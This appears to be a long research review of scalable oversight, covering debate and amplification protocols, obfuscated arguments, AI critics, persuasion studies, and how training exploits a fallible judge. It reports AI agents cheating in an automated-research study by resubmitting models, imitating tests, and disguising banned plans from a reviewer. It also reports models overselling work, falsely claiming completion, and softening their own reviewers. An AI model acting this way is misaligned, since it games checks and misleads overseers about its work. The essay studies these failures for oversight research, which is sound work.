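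Combining sound results can also go wrong. Suppose a new agent starts with a 50% chance of being a schemer, and ten papers each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the papers worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, although no paper contains a mistake of its own. Copies of one agent are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate and amplification can handle this, because they lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

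Leike is more optimistic, and claimed in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that academic research, including alignment research, is also easier to judge than to produce. Both he and his critics could be right, since judging research can be easier than producing it and still be too hard to do reliably.

### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives this plan its most direct support so far. It covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small model.

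The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code against the rules, which banned copying a stronger model's behaviour or using test data. The agents then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

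The best-scoring methods improved all ten behaviours on a further test that the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly still worked when tested with Petri, a program that examines a model's behaviour over several turns of conversation. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

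The comparison was tilted in the agents' favour because they could learn from each attempt, while the human researchers had to submit one idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

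In a smaller test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% in Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This resembles one step in a chain of overseers, but the capability gap was small, as the two models score 156 and 158 on a common index of AI capability. Petri was also used both to guide the search and to score the final result.

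Success in this study was much easier to check than success in conceptual research. Chen and colleagues chose these behaviours partly for that reason, and contrast them with scalable oversight and ELK, where no comparable tests exist. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then narrowed the title to failures that researchers have already characterised well. People also did some of the most important hard-to-judge work by deciding what to measure. When the agents had only one test score to improve, their methods did not generalise, so a poor choice of tests could have made a useless method look successful.

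Some agents cheated even though the rules were clear. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a test in their training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, and none of their reported methods came from one. But Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, and it might miss tricks that agents running the same model are good at.

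In conceptual research, an overseer can't fall back on a hidden test. Shlegeris's argument is also weaker there, because it assumes that people will eventually understand an action if they spend enough on it. That assumption is reasonable for a change to a program. But if experts have studied a safety argument for months and still disagree about whether it is sound, paying for more of their time may not produce a correct label.

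Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on completed research projects too recent to be in their training data. Researchers would give an agent the notes and code from partway through a project and ask it to continue. They already know how the project turned out, so they could compare the agent's judgement with that of the people who did the work.

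## Can an honest answer always be defended cheaply?

The theorem that ideal debaters can settle any question in PSPACE assumes that the honest debater finds a winning reply whenever one exists, but real debaters have limited time. If a dishonest debater can build a false argument in an hour and an honest one needs a thousand years to find the mistake, the judge hears no good objection and training rewards the falsehood. Amplification has a similar weakness, so this question affects whether either method is sound even in principle.

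### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems that were too hard for the judges. At first, dishonest debaters gained an advantage by avoiding precise answers, or by using an ambiguous word and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. The researchers changed the rules to stop this. For example, they let a debater question the opponent's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement. This made it harder for the opponent to change the statement's meaning later.

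One tactic, the obfuscated argument, still worked after the changes. The dishonest debater built a long argument from plausible steps, with a fatal error somewhere among them. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't tell which step was flawed. In problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw without going over every step.

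Someone can know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. For example, a computer can quickly establish that a large number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal its factors. Finding the factors of a well-chosen number is very hard, and widely used encryption depends on that difficulty. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split each range again.

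Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why the quick test is easier to trust than a search for factors. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because they resembled honest ones. An expert who has spent years solving similar problems may distrust an approach because it feels messy, but a judge without that experience can't check whether the feeling is right.

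There is also a general method for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can split each of them in the same way, using a new statement with even odds. After ten rounds, F rests on 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

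A judge who checks a sample of steps in such an argument learns very little about whether the whole argument holds. Suppose it has 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and each is 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others. The whole argument holds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it is probably wrong. A judge who inspects one step finds it sound 99.9% of the time, and a judge who inspects 100 finds no mistake about 90% of the time. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge. In both cases, one debater says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and the other says there isn't.

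Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless many steps are wrong. This means debaters with limited time can help the judge solve only problems in a complexity class called MA, where every "yes" answer has a proof of manageable length that a fast program can check using random choices. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more things than they could prove step by step to a layperson.

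Their evidence was informal. They described examples but did not measure how often the tactic worked or systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

### The same problem in amplification

Amplification can go wrong in this way without anyone trying to deceive. Suppose a person wants to know whether a large number is prime and asks the model X whether each of 1,000 ranges contains a factor. If the number is the product of two primes, at most two ranges do. X can't find the factors, so its best guess for each range is "no", and at least 998 of its answers are right. The person combines them and concludes that the number is prime. X could have given the right answer with the quick test for primality, but the person only asked it about the ranges.

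The general problem is that splitting a question can produce subquestions the model can't answer. Barnes and Christiano expected this to limit amplification because a tree built on such a split can look just like a good one until someone expands all of it. Adding levels to the tree doesn't help, and neither does voting among copies of X, since every copy would guess "no".

### Writing out the whole argument

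One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the first debater commit to every step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras took this approach in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In its simplest form, the debate works like the one about a circuit of logic gates. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Each step has to be small enough for a person to judge.

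If the computation takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. A dishonest Alice can't keep moving to harder subquestions, because each step is already simple enough for Bob to check. After training, developers can run the same debate without a person and accept Alice's output if Bob finds no fault.

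People don't always agree about a step, so the researchers also developed a version for uncertain judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version requires that small errors in such predictions don't have a large effect on the result. If every probability changes by some small amount, the probability of the final answer must change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves no human judgements once K² is as large as the number of steps. The constants in the proof are also so large that, even with K = 1, the published rules require about 20 million samples to settle one objection.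 The theorem is valuable because it shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

The protocol also requires that the debaters can accurately predict how people would judge any step, and that Alice can write out an argument that a person could in principle check in full. The second requirement means the protocol does not overcome the limit that Barnes and Christiano described. A model may reach an answer by a short line of reasoning that makes sense only in its own concepts, while the version a person could follow is too long for any system to write.

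### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims but changed Bob's job. He no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward that is larger the better her answer fits his figure.
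2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims and for how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
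5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher stakes.
6. At the last level, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's new figure.

Suppose Alice's false argument has ten necessary sub-claims. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to name the false one, and he would be right one time in ten. Under the new rules, he gives each sub-claim a 90% probability and adds that exactly one is false, so he gives the conclusion a probability of 0%. If Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing.

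Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under these rules, whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average reward close to what her share of correct answers would earn. They also proved that an honest Alice can get a higher reward against any Bob, if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument doesn't depend too delicately on any of them.

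Calling Bob's work "comparable" is generous when a claim has many parts, because the bound on it includes the factor 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so the researchers assume that *q* is small. They also show only that a suitable Bob exists. Their proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could exploit them, but these corrections use the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him another way.

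The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also assumes that Alice chooses a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it. The first published proof contained an error in the definition of a delicate argument. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

### Stable and unstable arguments

The condition on Alice's argument matters because Bob can use the same tactic against a true conclusion. Suppose all 1,000 steps of an honest argument are right. Bob gives each a 99.9% probability and claims that exactly one is false. He therefore gives the true conclusion a probability of 0%. But he is off by only 0.1 percentage points on each step, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any one of them.

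Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be stable. Suppose each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument is stable to degree ρ if the chance that these errors change the conclusion is then at most ρ × ε, even if the errors tend to occur together. When an argument has 1,000 steps and all are necessary, ρ is 1,000. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail.

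Overlapping evidence gives a much lower ρ. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies show that a drug works, and says that 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If 17 of the 66 are wrong at random, each has a 26% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice had only 50 supporting studies, one mistake would overturn the majority and ρ would be 50.

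Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, turned this measure into a simpler protocol. They published it in October 2026, and two of the researchers who had corrected the earlier proof led the work. It has four rules:

1. Alice splits her claim and states an answer to every sub-claim. If these answers don't imply her claim under a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, she loses.
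2. Bob calculates ρ for her argument. If it is above an agreed limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those on which the conclusion depends more.
4. The debate continues on that sub-claim in the same way until the judge can decide directly. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer.

Bob can pick sub-claims at random, without knowing which are false. If Alice is lying about the drug, at least 17 of her 66 supporting studies must fail, so the chance that a random pick finds one is at least 17/66, or about 26%. In general, his chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ at each level. Over *d* levels, the chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can reject is at least 1/ρᵈ, and repeating the debate raises it. The table applies this to a three-level debate in which every claim splits into 99 parts.

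| What the conclusion needs at each level | ρ | Debates needed to catch a lie, on average at most |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, and 66 of 99 parts support it | 3.9 | 59 |
| A majority, and 50 of 99 parts support it | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 parts | 99 | 970,299 |

In the first case, Bob has a 99% chance of catching a lie after about 270 debates. In the last, he needs as many debates as there are claims at the bottom of the tree, so he gains nothing over reading everything.

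An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer all its parts wins every debate. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one applies to each individual question, and each debater does best by following the rules, no matter what the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable because Bob doesn't need a strategy tailored to Alice's.

They also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that debaters and judges can ask people questions but can't inspect how they reach their answers. However Bob and the judge choose their *m* checks, some set of false claims would overturn the conclusion but have at most an *m*/ρᵈ chance of being checked. With 1,000 necessary steps that rest on separate questions, 100 checks therefore improve on blind acceptance by at most ten percentage points. Better protocols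 would need to make more use of what Bob knows or relax the black-box assumption. Some famous results about proofs relax it by using the internal structure of a computation, but nobody can inspect human judgement in that way.

### Questions that may lack stable arguments

A mathematical proof usually fails if one step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could have a program check such proofs, and save debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would work well if important questions divided clearly into these two groups, but the researchers describe that as an optimistic hope.

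Contracts are a difficult case because they need human interpretation, yet a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A close call is also unstable, however much evidence there is. If 50 of 99 studies support a claim, changing the result of one reverses the majority. Many safety questions are about whether anything is wrong anywhere. For example, a program is secure only if it has no exploitable hole, and a plan for guarding a diamond is safe only if no part of it tampers with the camera.

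Alice can sometimes find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. For example, she can offer many tests that cover a program's behaviour instead of defending every line, so her argument still holds if a few tests prove unreliable. This should work better for ordinary bugs than for a backdoor that responds to a single secret input, since all the tests might miss that input.

If Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses even when she is right. This is safer than accepting unstable arguments, because the judge couldn't tell which of them were true. But it means that debate still can't defend the honest arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano. The new protocols offer a way to avoid rewarding obfuscation, but they don't extend debate to every truth that a model knows. If useful work often depends on long chains of necessary steps, developers will either do without that work or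 accept it on grounds other than debate.

### Steering a judge with true statements

Even if a protocol always produced the right verdict, debaters could still influence what else the judge believes. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. A debater who wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can choose evidence that establishes the danger and also points to poor maintenance. The verdict is right and each statement may be accurate, but the judge also comes to believe that neglected maintenance is to blame, which nobody examined.

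*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem. It uses the doubly-efficient protocol for uncertain judgements, in which Alice states a probability at every step. She also knows the answer to another yes-or-no question, and shifts all her probabilities slightly up if it is "yes" and slightly down if it is "no". If the shift is small enough, an honest Bob has no grounds to object, and Alice's chance of winning changes by no more than about one or two percentage points.

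The information still accumulates, at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift, until the record reveals most of what there is to know about the other question. But it accumulates slowly. With K = 1, the proof covers shifts of up to 1/2,400, and if Alice's probabilities are near one half, she would need millions of steps to convey much.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object when Alice's probabilities lean the same way over a series of steps. A check over 100 steps can detect a steady shift one tenth the size of the smallest shift a one-step check can detect. In their theorem, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose shift is large enough for the new check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the check still misses smaller shifts.

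This remedy doesn't solve the problem of the bridge. Averaging can expose probabilities that are all slightly off, but a debater who steers the judge by choosing which accurate evidence to present may make no numerical error. The theorem also measures how much a record reveals about a hidden fact, not how much it misleads a person. Nobody has shown that AI debaters trained to win would steer judges in this way. Training them to win gives them no reason to do so unless they also have another aim, but it doesn't stop them either.

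### What the theorems leave to experiment

All three replies to the obfuscation problem assume that human judgement at the last step is correct or gives reliable probabilities. If people share a mistaken belief about the claims at the bottom of the tree, the debaters can follow the rules and still reach the wrong conclusion. Stability limits the damage from occasional errors but doesn't correct a bias that affects most of the evidence.

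The theorems also don't establish how often AI debaters would produce obfuscated arguments, or how many realistic questions have stable arguments. Researchers could train debaters under different rules on questions with known answers and see whether the honest side loses more often as arguments grow longer. They would need questions that experts can answer without being able to find every error in the arguments, because on easier questions a protocol that fails against obfuscation could look successful.

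Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that experimenters keep the main features of their protocol, but not necessarily every rule. Alice should choose where the debate goes, Bob should only have to express reasonable uncertainty, and Alice should earn a reward when she correctly predicts an inconsistency in his estimates. They also point out that developers can use Alice's average reward to tell whether training has worked, even without knowing the right answers.

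With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice with stable arguments can earn at least 1/256 on average. Against a sufficiently good Bob, an Alice who is right half the time can earn little more than half that. The reward in a single debate can be close to 1, so developers would need many thousands of debates to measure such a small gap. They would also need to know that Bob was good enough, because a poorly trained Bob would let a dishonest Alice earn a high reward too.

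## Does help from AI make a weaker judge accurate?

The theorems about debate rest on the more basic claim that people and weaker models choose right answers more often when a stronger system helps them. Researchers usually test this claim by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. They assign the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a model that has learned to sound right whether or not it is.

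### Judges who can't see the text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Each question had two possible answers. In a debate, two people who had the story defended opposite answers. In a consultancy, one person who had the story defended an answer picked at random. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. Consultants could write twice as much, so the judge could see equally long arguments in both formats. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop.

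The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as judges and debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although they saw only 3.5% of the story in an average debate. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

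When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations, and it lied unconvincingly. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. A more skilful liar would have made judges less accurate under consultancy.

Accuracy also hides how costly a confident mistake can be. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

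log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave the right answer and t is the number of times they extended the session. A judge who stopped at once and gave both answers 50% would score −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for human consultancies, so by this measure the judges would have done better to ignore the consultants and guess. Before the penalty for length, a judge who puts 95% on the right answer scores −0.07, and one who puts 95% on the wrong answer scores −4.32.

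In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of questions but had language models do all the arguing. For their main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the one it expected the judge to find most convincing. The table compares the two studies.

| Who argues | Who judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
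|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates also had a fair idea of when they were right. Keeping only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence would have left 65% of the questions, with 94% of those answered correctly. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

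In both studies, the debaters' main advantage was that they could read the story. In Khan and colleagues' tests, a model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story too, and 75.6% of the time when it had only the debate. The debaters helped the judge largely by finding the relevant passages. The debates also relied on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge couldn't tell. A debater that knows something it can't quote would face the same difficulty as the copy of the model that recognises camera tampering in the sensor data.

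Overseers often start with an opinion on the question, unlike people judging claims about an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, with judges who either shared the scientific consensus or were sceptical of it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, but judges with mainstream views benefited most. When those judges were wrong both before and after the session, their confidence rose even after debates, though by 9.9%, less than the 20.0% rise after consultancies.

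### Judges who can see everything

Judges may also have the same information as the debaters but less ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this as well as debates where only the debaters could read a text. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with an article that the judge could not read. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, and on these the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were equally capable or weaker models.

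Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. Consultancy is easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a more demanding comparison. On the questions with a hidden article, debate beat a judge who had no article but not a judge who could read it. On the other questions, weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate. This may be because developers train models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is a less familiar task.

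Assigning answers also differs from normal use, in which a model chooses its own answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran versions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, chose which answer to defend. Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts would reinforce the consultant's existing answers, including its mistakes. When a second debater argued against the choice, judges were slightly worse at accepting right choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones.

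### Critics that find bugs and invent them

OpenAI tried the simpler arrangement, a critic and no debate, on the kind of work its customers ask for. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to review code written by ChatGPT:

1. Contractors took working code and added a subtle bug, then wrote a description of it as if they had found it in a review.
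2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
3. They compared several reviews of the altered code, knowing exactly what a good review should mention.
4. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic by RLHF.

Someone who rates a review of unfamiliar code can't tell which faults the review has missed, and this kind of problem affects all training from judgements. Adding bugs to the code solved it, because the person who planted a bug could check whether the review had found it.

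In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path began with that name, so files in a neighbouring folder with a similar name would also pass. The trained critic, CriticGPT, caught the error. It caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's review to a person's in 63% of cases. Critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier raters had called flawless.

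The critics also invented bugs. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic finds 8 of them but raises a false alarm on 20% of the sound programs. The overseer receives 8 real warnings and 18 false ones, and may start rejecting good code or ignoring the critic. Most of the programs used to train the actual critics contained a bug, so they were a poor guide to how the critics would behave on mostly sound code.

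McAleese and colleagues dealt with this partly by having the model write 28 candidate reviews and choosing among them by quality score, with an adjustable bonus for each fault mentioned. A larger bonus produces a more thorough review with more false alarms. Contractors who started from the critic's review caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but passed on fewer invented ones, mostly by deleting comments they didn't believe, which works only while people can recognise false alarms.

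### Debate as a source of reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a setup closer to the way developers would use these methods. A stronger model, the proposer, answers a question, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. In training, that decision would determine the proposer's reward. In debate, the same strong model also plays a critic, which first gives its own assessment of the answer, with reasons. The judge always sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. The strong model never has to argue against its own assessment, so consultancy, where the proposer defends its answer unopposed, is a fairer comparison than in the earlier experiments.

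The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check. They measured the judge by macro-F1, which works as follows. For right answers and wrong answers separately, they calculate

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct and R is the share of such answers that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 74% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything is accurate 74% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 43%, because it never identifies a wrong answer.

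| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone (proposer / judge) | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code: 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code: 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code: 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic: 63% / 13% | +14.0 points |
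| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic: 61% / 29% | +15.7 points |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, without rejecting many more right ones. This helps training more than rejecting fewer right answers would, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to give more like it, while rejecting a right one only wastes a good example.

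Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles itself and still became a much better judge with debate, so weakness alone doesn't prevent debate from working. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better at telling right answers from wrong than a judge who saw only the problem and the answer, so it had nothing useful to add. The judge also worked through the problem itself less often. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancies, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic was present, because it tended to summarise what the others had said. Both faults occurred in both pairs, so the study doesn't show whether either alone would make debate useless.

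In the successful pairs, the judge's final macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. Developers who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. Debate is more valuable when developers can't trust the critic, but these critics had no incentive to mislead. The experiment shows that a weaker judge can use honest help, but not whether it can resist being misled.

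*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* provides a little evidence on that second ability. It reports simulations in which one model questioned another about its answers to very hard exam questions. In two tests, the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, and the questioning model rejected most of these defences. But in ordinary use, the answers that the questioning model accepted without changes were more accurate than the rest only for some tasks and pairs of models.

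### Persuasion without an opponent

A judge with a single AI adviser may face a better persuader than any human expert. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

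The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their own past conversations. Afterwards, AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length. Without the restriction, it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In a separate experiment, people gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to AI than after talking to professional fundraisers.

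AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's suspicion that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline helps little in training, because the overseer assigns the reward straight after reading the argument.

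Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion, so their study doesn't show how often AI would lead a judge to a wrong answer. It resembles consultancy more than debate because nobody argued the other side. Khan and colleagues' debates were also limited to 900 words in total, which removes much of the advantage of saying more. But a word limit doesn't help people recognise a false claim. They need evidence they can check or an opponent who will point out the false claim, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested neither.

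### When training learns the judge's mistakes

All these experiments test how well a judge evaluates answers from models that haven't trained against that judge. A judge who does well in such a test may do much worse once a model has learned what that judge approves of.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to hard questions are right, and the judge approves 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, the judge approves 190 that are right and 80 that are wrong, so about 70% of approved answers are right. Now suppose training teaches the model to make its wrong answers more convincing, and the judge, with the same standards as before, approves 40% of them. The judge then approves 320 wrong answers along with the 190 right ones, so only about 37% of approved answers are right.

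A few attempts at each answer can be enough to produce such a rise. If a model can write five versions of a wrong answer, each with an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance that the judge would approve at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Right answers can't gain as much, because the judge already approves nearly all of them. Optimising for approval therefore helps wrong answers more, even if the model treats both the same way.

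When Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive by choosing from more drafts, the judge's accuracy fell, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer improved more than those arguing for the right one. The models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for the truth, so they had more room to improve at arguing for falsehoods.

Wen and colleagues found the same effect in actual training, where RLHF made people more likely to accept wrong answers without making the model better at the tasks. Their judges had no AI help. The critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reduced approval of wrong answers by at most ten percentage points. In the example, lowering that approval from 40% to 30% would raise the share of approved answers that are right from 37% to 44%. That would be useful, but it would reverse less than a quarter of the drop that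 training had caused.

Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes what this may look like in newer systems. He had been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long and difficult projects, often with little human supervision. In his experience, the models oversold their work, skipped parts that were hard to check and claimed to have finished. They seemed to be improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well. He suspects the main cause is training that rewards the wrong things on tasks that are hard to grade.

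A second copy of the model often helped as a reviewer, but its failures were systematic. Reviewers sometimes believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even after Greenblatt had told them which kind of cheating to look for. Their ratings could be a poor guide to progress, partly because attempts that cheated looked better while accomplishing less. Agents that appointed their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a gentler review. In one project, a model combined several solutions to a problem without pointing out that one of them was blatantly cheating, though it said so immediately when Greenblatt asked.

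This is one researcher's experience, and he says his projects are harder to check than most people's and so more likely to bring out these faults. His experience fits the prediction that optimising for a fallible judge produces work that looks better than it is, but he had no comparison group and couldn't always tell bad intentions from lack of ability. He thought it about 70% likely that these particular faults would be much rarer within a year, but expected similar ones to persist wherever experts disagree about what good work is.

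### Helpers that make the same mistakes

A gullible reviewer is especially risky when it is a copy of the model it reviews, because the two may overlook the same things. Suppose a judge and a critic each miss 30% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, both miss only 9%. In general, if each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, both miss a share

p² + r·p(1 − p).

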